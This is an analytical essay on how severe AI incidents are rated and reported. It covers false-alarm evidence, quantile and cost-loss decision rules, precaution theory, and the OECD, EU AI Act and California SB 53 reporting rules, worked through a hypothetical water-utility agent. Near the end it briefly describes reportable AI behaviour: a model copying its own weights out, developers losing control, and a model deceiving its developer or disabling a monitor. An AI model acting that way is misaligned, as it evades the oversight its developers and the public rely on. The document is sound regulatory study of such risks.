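The other worry about inflation is that people stop responding. The best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, because forecasters issue thousands of them and can check each one. On average, 75% of these warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado occurs, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019).

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated how deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 varied with the local false-alarm ratio, holding other influences on casualties constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

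This effect is large, and it was measured in deaths rather than questionnaire answers. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone took shelter, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the statistics did not capture, such as how sturdy the houses are or how far people live from a shelter. They also found that false alarms and warning time had effects of about the same size, so forecasters had no clear reason to give up warning time to reduce false alarms, or the reverse.

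Forecasters later made such a trade anyway. In 2017 The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that they had raised the threshold for warnings, which meant fewer false alarms but more missed storms and less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit despite those risks.

Results are weaker and less consistent in later studies that asked people what they did. In four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto found that neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether the person took protective action. Residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their estimates of the local false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual one. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if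 anything, more likely to take shelter. In survey research published four years earlier, people also did not know their local ratio, but those in counties with higher ratios were less likely to respond to warnings.

If people misjudge how often warnings fail, it is hard to see how the failures would change their behaviour. Perhaps people react to a few memorable false alarms without estimating a ratio, or perhaps the casualty figures reflect something else about the places where forecasters over-warn. Surveys can also mislead, because people may describe the sensible thing to do instead of what they did. Together, the studies support at most a modest effect of false alarms on the public's response, and it is uncertain whether there is any effect.

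The psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn avoided the problem of differing regions by running an experiment. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), volunteers decided each simulated night whether to spend money on salting a town's roads, using a forecast of the lowest temperature and a recommendation from a decision aid. They paid a large penalty if they did not salt the roads and the temperature fell below freezing. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often the aid recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing.

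Volunteers whose decision aid gave many false alarms trusted it less, followed it less and made worse decisions. Reducing false alarms slightly made no significant difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions. The experiment supports the idea that false alarms reduce compliance, but it also suggests that a moderate reduction in them would help less than telling people the odds.

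### Do these results apply to rare disasters?

The volunteers in the experiment got advice many times and learned within seconds whether it had been right. Residents of tornado country may hear several warnings a year, all about the same kind of event and each over in less than an hour. Someone who hears about a possible national disaster once in five years gets much less practice at judging warnings. Worst-case ratings for such events could prove too high several times before people noticed a pattern, if they noticed one at all.

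Rare warnings may do more damage each time they prove false, however, because they get more attention and require more of people, such as evacuating a region or closing schools. A household that waits out a false tornado warning in the basement loses half an hour. But if a government shuts down 140 water systems because of a rating and nothing is found, the operators will remember it when the next warning comes.

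The tornado studies compare areas with false-alarm ratios above and below 75%, so they can't show what happens at 99%, where the worst-case scores for software lie. They also didn't involve professionals who handle alerts all day. For the public, severe AI incidents would probably resemble rare disasters. Staff at a company or regulator that received hundreds of incident reports a month would be closer to the software teams. The main danger for them is the one Martinuz and Ceravolo measured, that important cases get lost among others with the same rating.

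### Nine years of coloured alerts

The United States used a public severity scale for terrorism, the Homeland Security Advisory System, from 2002 to 2011. It had five levels: green for low risk, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. Officials chose the colour by asking whether the information about a threat was credible and corroborated, how specific or imminent the threat was, and how grave the consequences could be. Because one colour combined confidence, likelihood and severity, the public could not tell which of them had changed.

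The nationwide alert level began at yellow, and officials raised it to orange five times between September 2002 and the start of 2004. No attack in the United States followed any of these alerts. People reacted strongly at first. During the second orange alert, in February 2003, federal officials advised households to stock up on plastic sheeting and duct tape, and shops in some cities sold out. In spring 2003, the US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending about $70 million a week on extra security because of the alert level and the war in Iraq.

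Officials never lowered the national level to blue or green. They used red once, for three days in August 2006, for flights from Britain to the United States, after British police arrested a group planning to blow up airliners. Commercial aviation then stayed at orange until the system ended, so passengers heard the same airport announcement for more than four years, whether or not the government had learned anything new.

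In 2009 Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, asked a task force to review the system. The task force reported that the public was at best indifferent to the system and at worst lacked confidence in it. In April 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Officials would now issue an alert only about a credible threat, and each alert would describe the threat, recommend what to do and give an expiry date.

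They then issued no alerts at all, whereas the previous scale had never fallen below its middle level. In December 2015 Jeh Johnson, Napolitano's successor, acknowledged that the threshold had been too high for the system to be used, and the department added a milder notice, the bulletin, for general trends.

The orange alerts are weaker evidence about false alarms than the tornado studies, because nobody can count how many were false. An attacker may give up when security tightens, and the public rarely learns what the intelligence was. The alerts are better evidence about how levels get revised. An official who lowers a level risks blame if an attack follows, and has nothing to lose by leaving it alone. The UK government did lower its 2009 influenza worst case twice in three months, but it had new data on deaths to justify each cut. Evidence that a terrorist threat has passed is much harder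 to get, so an alert without an expiry date tends to stay in force.

### When the worst does not happen

A mild outcome does not make a worst-case rating false. A flaw scored 9.8 may let any stranger on the internet take over the computer, as the scorer meant, even if nobody exploits it. The score would be wrong if the attack turned out to need a password. NVD assigns a 10.0 when a vendor withholds the details, and that score often has to come down for this reason, even though it was a defensible choice at the time.

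A high rating may itself lead to a mild outcome. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that AI tools for finding flaws could help attackers hijack systems, and reported that its own model had found more than 23,000 problems in software. VulnCheck notes that only 126 of these had become published flaws by the middle of the year, and that attackers had used just one. VulnCheck concluded that people had overhyped the danger relative to the evidence. That may be right, but the numbers would be the same if developers had fixed the worst flaws before attackers learned of them, or if attackers had not yet tried the rest. Of 1,061 published flaws that AI helped to find, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. This suggests that an AI-found flaw is no more dangerous than the average flaw, though there may be many more of them.

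A run of mild outcomes can also happen by chance. If Piet's odds of one in twenty are right, there is still a 36% chance that none of twenty such events will reach its worst case (0.95²⁰). A clean record would be strong evidence against his odds only after about sixty events, when the chance of such a record falls to about 5%. Software teams see sixty high scores in a day or two, but severe incidents are so rare that a rater might not see sixty in a career.

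After a single incident, investigators can test whether the worst case was possible. In the water case, engineers could take one of the 140 systems offline, log in with the agent's account and try to raise the chlorine dose. If the pumps delivered a dangerous dose, Piet's 5 described a real danger, even if no one was hurt. If a limiter built into the equipment stopped the dose at a safe level, his 5 was too high from the start, and the remaining question would be whether he could have learned of the limiter by Wednesday evening.

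## When is it worth rating an event on its worst case?

Even if engineers showed that the agent's account could have poisoned a town, Piet's 5 might still have been a poor choice on Wednesday evening, because a real danger can be too improbable to set the rating. How probable it must be depends on how much damage would result from rating the incident too high or too low. With rough figures for the odds and the damage, a rater can find the best single level with a short calculation.

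### Weighing the two errors

Suppose Dana and Piet agree that the water incident has a 55% chance of turning out to deserve a 2, a 25% chance of a 3, a 13% chance of a 4 and a 7% chance of a 5. The 7% covers the one-in-twenty chance of a mass poisoning and a small chance that pumps fail across much of the country. They also agree that each level of understatement does harm u and each level of overstatement does harm o.

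A rater can start at 2, which the event has already reached, and consider raising the level one step at a time. If the event deserves more than the current level, the step removes one level of understatement and saves u. If it doesn't, the step adds one level of overstatement and costs o. Let q be the probability that the event deserves the current level or less. The step is worth taking if

u × (1 − q) > o × q

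which is the same as

q < u / (u + o)

The rater therefore raises the rating until q reaches u/(u + o). Statisticians call the resulting severity level the u/(u + o) quantile of the rater's probabilities. If understating is five times as bad as overstating, the fraction is 5/6, or about 83%. The rater moves past Level 2, where q is 55%, and Level 3, where it is 80%, and stops at Level 4, where it is 93%.

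The table shows the expected cost of each possible rating, counting one level of overstatement as 1.

| Understating costs, compared with overstating | Quantile | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Rating 5 | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 2.28 | 2 |
| 2 times as much | 67% | 1.44 | 1.09 | 1.49 | 2.28 | 3 |
| 5 times as much | 83% | 3.60 | 1.90 | 1.70 | 2.28 | 4 |
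| 19 times as much | 95% | 13.68 | 5.68 | 2.68 | 2.28 | 5 |

With these odds, the best level changes from 2 to 3 when rating too low is about 1.2 times as bad as rating too high, from 3 to 4 when it is 4 times as bad, and from 4 to 5 when it is about 13 times as bad. Dana and Piet could agree on every fact and probability and still defend any level from 2 to 5, depending on how bad they think each kind of error is.

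*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) credits this statistical result to work by Koenker and Bassett in 1978. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021), by Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, applies it to weather warnings with several levels. Its version of the rule is easier to use, and is to choose the highest level whose chance of being reached or exceeded is above a fixed threshold. At 5 to 1 the threshold is about 17%. The water incident has a 20% chance of deserving a 4 or more and a 7% chance of deserving a 5, so the answer is again 4.

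A mistake at the top of a scale usually matters more than one at the bottom, especially if each level stands for ten times the harm of the one below. Taggart and colleagues allow for this by giving each boundary between levels its own weight. If the same weight applies to overstating and understating, it doesn't change which level is best, because only the ratio between how bad the two errors are matters. If that ratio also differs from boundary to boundary, the rule can contradict itself. For example, the two errors might be equally bad at the boundary between 2 and 3, while understating is 19 times as bad as overstating at the boundary between 4 and 5. The 45% chance of a 3 or more is then too low to justify a rating above 2, but the 7% chance of a 5 is high enough to justify a rating of 5. For public warnings, Taggart and colleagues advise using one ratio throughout.

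The rating changes if "best" is defined differently. The IAEA advises publishing the best judgement of the final outcome, which could mean the most probable level (2), the average level (2.72, which rounds to 3) or the level that matches the average harm. If each level is ten times as harmful as the one below, the average harm is about 86 times that of a Level 2 event, which is close to a Level 4. Four-fifths of that average comes from the 7% chance of a Level 5. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) matches each of these summaries to the kind of error it minimises, and recommends treating the whole set of probabilities as the forecast and any single figure as a decision based on it. A 4 chosen by the quantile rule is such a decision, and a reader who takes it as a description of what has happened will be misled.

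### Dana's rule and Piet's rule as extremes

Dana's rating is the lowest level the event can still turn out to deserve. This is the 0% quantile, which is the best choice only if understating the severity does no harm. If understating and overstating are equally harmful, 2 is the best rating in the water case only because that level has more than half the probability. If the odds were 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%, the best rating would be 3, but Dana would still choose 2 because she doesn't take the odds into account.

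The worst conceivable outcome is the 100% quantile, and choosing it makes sense only if overstating severity does no harm. Piet leaves out highly unlikely outcomes, so his quantile is slightly lower. Any cut-off implies how much worse it is to understate severity than to overstate it. Ignoring outcomes with less than a 1% chance is the best policy if understating is 99 times as bad as overstating. A 5% cut-off implies that it is 19 times as bad, and a 20% cut-off implies 4 times.

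With a 5% cut-off Piet's level is 5, and with a 10% cut-off it is 4. UK planners have no set cut-off, so two officials can act on very different views of how harmful a false alarm is without either stating their view.

Some philosophers don't define "reasonable" by probability. David Resnik proposes taking reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. He counts a threat as plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as a known mechanism or a precedent, and he accepts that a plausible threat may be almost certain never to happen. By this test the poisoning is plausible, since the account reached the dosing controls and a setting changed at one utility. The test can rule out far-fetched scenarios, but it doesn't tell a rater how severe a rating to give, because the mechanism that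 could poison one town could also, with enough bad luck, poison a hundred.

### When the harm keeps growing

So far the odds have concerned a fixed outcome that investigators gradually uncover. Some harms grow while investigators work. Suppose the harm doubles every d days and it takes L days to confirm. The figure that investigators can confirm today describes the situation L days ago, and since then the harm has doubled L/d times. The confirmed figure is therefore too low by a factor of

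2^(L/d)

Suppose AI agents run a fraud in which the number of victims doubles every 3 days, and banks need 30 days to confirm each case. The number of victims doubles ten times during those 30 days, so the confirmed count is too low by a factor of 1,024. By the time the banks have confirmed 50 victims, there are about 51,000. On a scale where each level is ten times the one below, a rating based on the confirmed count stays three levels too low for as long as the growth continues.

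These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the number of victims doubles every 6 days instead of every 3, the factor falls from 1,024 to 32, which is one and a half levels. If it doubles every 2 days, the factor is about 33,000, or four and a half levels. Early in an incident, nobody is likely to know the doubling time that precisely. The formula therefore supports estimating the present harm, with wide odds around the estimate, and then applying the quantile rule to those odds, but it doesn't by itself support Piet's worst case.

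The argument fails where harm does not grow. The 300 households lost water pressure for four hours, and a report that reached Dana a month later would give the same number. Harm that grows by a constant amount each day causes a much smaller error than harm that keeps doubling. After 60 days, a count that runs 30 days behind is too low by a factor of two. Growth also stops once everything that can be affected has been. If a fault spread among the 140 utilities, doubling every 3 days from a single one, it would reach all of them in about three weeks, and the confirmed count could never be too low by more than a factor of 140.

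Taggart and colleagues expect that an early weather warning should often need a higher probability than a later one, so that forecasters retract fewer warnings. The IAEA's concern about ratings that keep changing is a similar reason for caution early on. But waiting another day for better data doesn't make a storm larger, whereas it does give a fraud that doubles every 3 days more time to grow.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes US government guidance, in force until 2023, that let officials defer a decision while they gathered data but reminded them that delay also has costs. He doubts that officials can usually work out those costs, because doing so takes the same information they are waiting for. Growing harm is a partial exception, because an official who knows even roughly how fast the harm doubles can estimate what a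 week of waiting would add.

### Acting on a probability

A level matters most when it leads someone to act, and for a single action there is a simpler rule. Taking a precaution has a cost, whether or not the danger turns out to be real. Doing nothing costs the loss multiplied by its probability. It is therefore worth acting if

probability > cost of the action ÷ loss it would prevent

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that a mass poisoning would do $200 million of damage. Suspending the agent's account for a night costs $20,000 in overtime, so it is worth doing if the chance of a poisoning is above 0.01%. Cutting off the water at all 140 utilities until inspectors have checked every dosing system costs $40 million, so it is worth doing only if the chance is above 20%. If the chance is 5%, the head of operations should suspend the account and leave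 the water on. The second threshold is 2,000 times the first because the second action costs 2,000 times as much.

An action costs less if it can be reversed. If engineers expect to finish reading the logs in five days, suspending the account costs at most $100,000, because they can restore it once the logs show no problem. That raises the threshold to only 0.05%. A utility that drains a reservoir bears the full cost even if the next day's test finds nothing wrong. An action that might not work is worth taking only if the worst case is more probable. If suspending the account would stop a misbehaving agent but not an intruder with other passwords, it might prevent only half of the expected loss, which would double its threshold.

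According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall, who has written on precaution, adds that officials should need less proof before using remedies that also produce evidence. Suspending the account is one such remedy, because if the strange logins continue, somebody else is making them.

Taggart and colleagues point out that someone who fails to act when the danger is real loses the damage minus the cost of the precaution, while someone who acts needlessly loses only that cost. A ratio of 19 to 1 between these losses therefore means that the precaution costs a twentieth of the damage it prevents. By the same cost-loss reasoning, when attackers exploit only 0.8% of the software flaws scored 7.0 or more, fixing all of them is worthwhile only if an exploited flaw costs more than 125 times as much as a fix.

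A worst-case rating is therefore a good reason to take steps that need little effort and can be undone, but a poor reason to take steps that need a lot of effort or are permanent. The danger is that people deciding on both kinds of step see the same rating of 5.

### When nobody can give the odds

Every rule so far needs probabilities, and the raters may not have any worth using. When people can list the possible outcomes but can't put probabilities on them, they face Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who drew attention to the problem in 1921. *Dark Speculation* (2025) finds a deeper difficulty with the most advanced AI, where nobody may have thought of some of the relevant events. A worst-case rating doesn't help with those, because raters can only rate outcomes they have thought of.

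One response is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited version of it in 2006, with an example that Sunstein quotes. Option A pays $100 or gets you shot, and option B pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B looks clearly better. It looks foolish only if you learn that the chance of being shot is one in ten million.

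Gardiner doesn't recommend maximin in general. Drawing on John Rawls, he sets conditions:

- reliable probabilities are unavailable
- the people deciding care little about what they could gain beyond the guaranteed minimum
- the other options have outcomes that nobody could accept
- the threats are realistic

Suspending the agent's account meets all of Gardiner's conditions, at least while the odds are unknown, because a night of scheduling repairs by hand is a small loss. Cutting off the water doesn't meet them, because people care a great deal about having water. The cost-loss rule leads to the same two decisions here.

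Sunstein has long criticised worst-case reasoning. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he objected that the precautionary principle, which calls for action against possible harms before science has proved them, "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Banning something can also be dangerous, so no choice avoids every possible harm. In *Maximin* (2020), he rejected maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, as a general rule for regulators because it would probably make people worse off, though he found it attractive in some special cases.

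His most telling example, from the 2024 essay, is a society facing a large number of possible catastrophes of unknown probability and an equal number of ordinary dangers, some with a 90% chance of happening. Removing any of them is expensive. A society that follows maximin spends its money on the catastrophes first, and may have nothing left after removing one, even for the dangers that are almost certain. A regulator with a thousand incident reports, each of which could conceivably become a 5, would be in the same position.

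He also objects that Gardiner's version may be trivial. Everyone agrees to avoid a catastrophe when doing so costs almost nothing, and real disputes arise because precautions are expensive. This is a fair criticism of maximin as a guide to climate policy, but it is weaker for incident ratings, where many of the first steps take little effort and people still fail to take them because nobody has confirmed any harm.

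Sunstein rejects two other common objections. Economists have complained that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, but he answers that this assumes the probabilities are known, and they aren't. Others, including Milton Friedman, have argued that probabilities are never missing, because people's choices reveal the odds they have in mind. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices also reveal odds, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the chance of being hit by a car.

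Defenders of precaution have responded to the charge that it leads to paralysis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall argues that Sunstein is attacking a principle few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. Daniel Steel adds a consistency requirement, which rules out a precaution if the same principle would also count against it. Gardiner also has critics on the other side. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single decision rule captures what careful people do, citing a handful of practices from navigation.

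The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Sunstein ultimately accepts strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses an earlier principle of his to argue that governments may regulate AI before they have conclusive evidence of an existential threat. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often the probabilities are truly unknown. Sunstein thinks officials are rarely completely ignorant of them and can usually at least give a range, such as 1% to 5%.

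A rough range of probabilities is often enough to decide whether to act. If Dana and Piet can say only that the chance of a poisoning is between 1% and 15%, suspending the account is worthwhile anywhere in that range, while cutting off the water isn't worthwhile even at 15%. They need a more precise estimate only for actions whose thresholds fall within the range. Gardiner's fourth condition also depends on some knowledge of probabilities. Sunstein notes that anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic is already roughly judging its probability. A rater who leaves "highly unlikely" outcomes out of a reasonable worst case is doing the same.

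Minimax regret, an alternative to maximin, also needs no odds. It compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight and picks the one whose largest possible regret is smallest. The losses u and o are already regrets, because they compare a wrong level with the right one. Suppose a rater knows only that the event will deserve something from 2 to 5, and that each level of understatement is twice as bad as a level of overstatement. If one level of overstatement counts as 1, the largest possible regret is 3 for a rating of 5, 4 for a rating of 3, and 2 for a rating of 4, so minimax regret gives 4. It would give 5 only if understating were more than three times as bad as overstating. Even a rater who knows nothing about the odds therefore has no general reason to rate at the worst case.

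### How much weight a bad outcome deserves

People can also agree on how likely and how bad each outcome is and still disagree about how much risk to accept. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that a reasonable person may give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone justifies, while still counting the better ones, unlike maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. In one of her illustrations, a cautious person squares the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, so a 50% chance of a good result counts as only 25%.

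In the water case, if rating too high is as bad as rating too low, this weighting changes the best level from 2 to 3. The change is modest because Buchak's cautious person still takes the harm of a false alarm into account.

She expects such differences to matter most in one-off decisions with very bad possible outcomes. Over many repeated choices the results average out, and cautious and bold people make much the same choices. A software team that rates fifty flaws a day can therefore go by the averages, but a government that rates one national emergency in ten years can't, and two sensible ministers might rate it differently. Buchak also proposes that someone who decides for others without knowing their attitude to risk should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, which would move a public rater some way towards Piet's position.

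*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates this kind of caution from the pessimism of someone who doesn't trust the odds. Piet may hold either view. If he chose 5 because engineers hadn't read 120 sets of logs, he should lower his rating as they read them. If he chose it because a poisoning would be so terrible, clean logs will lead him to lower it only as far as they make a poisoning less likely.

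### Whose costs the rater counts

All of this assumes that raters weigh errors by the harm to the public. But errors also affect the raters themselves, who may therefore choose a different level without lying about the evidence. Suppose understating the level would harm the public five times as much as overstating it, so that the right level is 4. A company that fears for its reputation may consider the two errors about equally bad and choose 2. An official who expects to lose her job if people die, and to hear nothing more about a false alarm, may use a ratio of 19 to 1 and choose 5.

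Politicians can have the opposite incentive from officials who fear blame. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, warns that politicians may delay a precaution without good reason when it costs money now and its benefits come in the distant future.

Performance targets can distort ratings too. The Australian bureau wanted its fire weather warnings to catch at least 70% of dangerous days, with no more than 40% of warnings proving false. Taggart and colleagues show that if forecasters trying to meet these targets had caught plenty of dangerous days by late in the year but issued too many false alarms, their best strategy would be to warn only when danger was almost certain. Some standard accuracy scores have the opposite effect and reward forecasters for warning of a rare event when its probability is just over 1%.

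The paper proposes a fairer test, which gives the forecaster a penalty of u for each level too low and o for each level too high. Over many cases, a forecaster gets the best score by giving honest probabilities and applying the quantile rule. The paper applies the test to two years of rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, treating a missed warning as three times as bad as a false one. Meteorologists' forecasts led to 219 warnings of very heavy rain, of which 65 were right. Forecasts from an automated system led to 48, of which 27 were right. The total penalties were almost the same, but the meteorologists had overestimated the probability of heavy rain, and they would have scored about 7% better by warning only above 34% instead of 25%. The automated system had underestimated it. People who rate severe AI incidents have no comparable record, so nobody can yet correct their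 probabilities in this way.

The basis of a rating also affects how hard people look for evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alessandra Arcuri's argument that a company has a reason to study its product if it must show the product is safe, but may prefer not to know if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. The company that sold the agent has similar incentives. Under Dana's rule, unread logs keep the level down, so the company gains by reading slowly. Under Piet's rule, the quickest way to lower the level is to read the remaining 120 logs.

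## What must an AI incident have caused before the rules call it serious?

Besides choosing between Dana's 2 and Piet's 5, the company that sold the water agent may have to report the incident to a government. Reporting laws mostly match Dana's approach to harm, because an event usually has to have injured someone, damaged something or broken a law before a company must report it. They often require less proof of the cause than she might, and some accept a suspicion.

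A reporting law sets a single threshold, and a company whose incident crosses it must file a report by a deadline. A severity scale sorts incidents by how bad they were, usually for statistics, and doesn't require anyone to act.

### The OECD's line between incidents and hazards

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* introduces definitions that took its expert group and member governments more than 18 months to agree. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

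- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't is a hazard. The definitions set no minimum amount of harm, so if the agent made the logins, the four-hour stoppage at one pumping station is an incident. The logins at the other ten utilities, where engineers have found no damage, are hazards.

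Perset and Aranda also define a serious AI incident, which requires a death or comparably grave harm. An AI disaster disrupts a whole community and may exceed its ability to cope. A serious AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to either. Piet could therefore call the water case a serious hazard and Dana could call it an incident, and both would be using the OECD's terms correctly.

The OECD doesn't specify how sure anyone must be that AI was the cause. The people who run the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accept much weaker evidence. Their definition, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, covers an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated". That suits a public archive, where a mistaken entry does little harm, but it would be harsh to fine someone on that basis.

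*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* proposes finer divisions than the OECD's. A hazard is a flaw in the system itself, and it becomes a "situation" once the system comes into contact with the outside world. An event that follows is either a near miss or a harm event. In the water case, the hazard might be an account with too many permissions, and the situation began when 140 utilities installed the agent. A login that changed nothing would be a near miss, and the stopped pumps were a harm event.

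### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes. Sidhu and colleagues give the list:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
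- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is close to the OECD's list, but the threshold is higher. As of Wednesday evening, the water case doesn't meet it, because the pumps restarted after four hours and nobody is known to be ill. A literal reading of "irreversible" would exclude even a week-long power cut, although a cut that long would probably cause serious harm to health or property, which counts separately.

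An incident that breaches fundamental rights is serious even if it injures no one. If a recruitment system unlawfully rejects women, the breach is enough, even if every rejected applicant soon finds a better job. For the other outcomes, the harm must have occurred. If an engineer stopped an AI agent just before it released a lethal dose of chlorine, the event would not be a serious incident.

### How sure a provider must be of the cause

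*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to report serious incidents. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. It must notify the authorities of the country where the incident occurred as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident.

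The test is looser when someone has died. The provider must report "as soon as it suspects" that the system was responsible, and within 10 days at the latest. For an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days, and the paragraph that sets this limit contains no separate test of causation. Providers may send an incomplete report and finish it later, since few companies could trace a cause in two days.

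Requiring less proof for worse harms fits the cost-loss rule. Reporting a death takes about as much work as reporting a damaged car, but missing a fatal fault does far more harm, so a smaller probability justifies the report. But the Act puts no figure on "reasonable likelihood", so if the company thinks there is an even chance that an intruder made the logins, one lawyer could advise reporting and another waiting.

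It is also unclear when the 15-day limit starts. It runs from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the "serious incident". But by definition, an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a company could argue that it wasn't aware of one until it had linked the harm to the system. A regulator could answer that this reading leaves little meaning in the words "in any event", which introduce the limit.

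If the water case ends with engineers learning of the poisoning on the tenth day, and the agent probably caused it, the company must report at once, and no later than day 25. It had nothing to report before the tenth day, because the possible poisoning of a town doesn't count until somebody is hurt. The authority that receives the report has seven days to take appropriate measures. Before telling the authorities, the company may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later search for causes. It could suspend the agent's account, but it shouldn't retrain the agent to see whether the logins stop.

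Article 73 covers only high-risk AI systems, which for water supply means safety components. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Tools meant only to make a service more efficient don't have a safety purpose. An agent that schedules repairs looks like such a tool, so the company might argue that it had no duty to report even after the poisoning. The utilities would reply that the failure plainly endangered people, because it put some in hospital.

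Providers do not have to report some deaths under Article 73 because other laws cover them. If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, the AI Act requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Medical device law has its own system for reporting injuries and deaths.

### The European postponement

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as employment, credit and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

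The amending regulation postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it formally began on time. It probably binds nobody yet, though, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, listed incident reporting among the delayed rules when negotiators reached their provisional deal. A recital in the regulation also supports this reading, since under it equivalent rules for machinery, including those based on Article 73, should apply by 2 August 2028, in line with the high-risk rules.

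If the water agent went on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. If it was meant for public authorities, its provider must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An incident like the one in the example could therefore happen in 2029 without any duty to report it under Article 73.

The regulation also changes who receives some reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, will receive reports from the providers it exclusively supervises. These are mainly companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. Reports about critical infrastructure still go to national authorities.

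Companies have had little official help in interpreting these terms. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November.

### General-purpose models in Europe

The postponement did not change the reporting timetable for providers of the largest general-purpose models, as the National Law Review notes. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required them to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, but it sets no deadline in days.

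The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the numbers. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A company that signed must send the AI Office a first report within these limits:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control
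- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The company must report if it has established, or thinks it reasonably likely, that its model was involved in causing the outcome. The deadline runs from when the company learns of that involvement, which avoids some of the uncertainty in Article 73. The company must then update the report at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and file a final report within 60 days of the incident's end. A provisional rating should work in much the same way, with an early statement followed by scheduled corrections.

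The five-day category departs most clearly from waiting for harm. The code treats the breach itself as the outcome to report, so a developer doesn't have to find out what a thief did with stolen weights. This is still not a worst-case rule, because a plausible future theft is not enough, and the breach must have happened or be reasonably likely to have happened.

### California's four categories

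California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law defines frontier models by the very large amount of computation used to train them. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote.

| What happened | Harm that must have occurred |
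|---|---|
| Someone gained access to, modified or copied a model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialised | Some resulting harm |
| The developer lost control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None |

The last row is the only one that needs no confirmed harm, but the deception must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer must therefore be sure of the behaviour and judge what it could lead to. A developer that catches a model disabling a monitor during ordinary work has to decide whether the increase in risk is material, and has an interest in deciding that it is not material.

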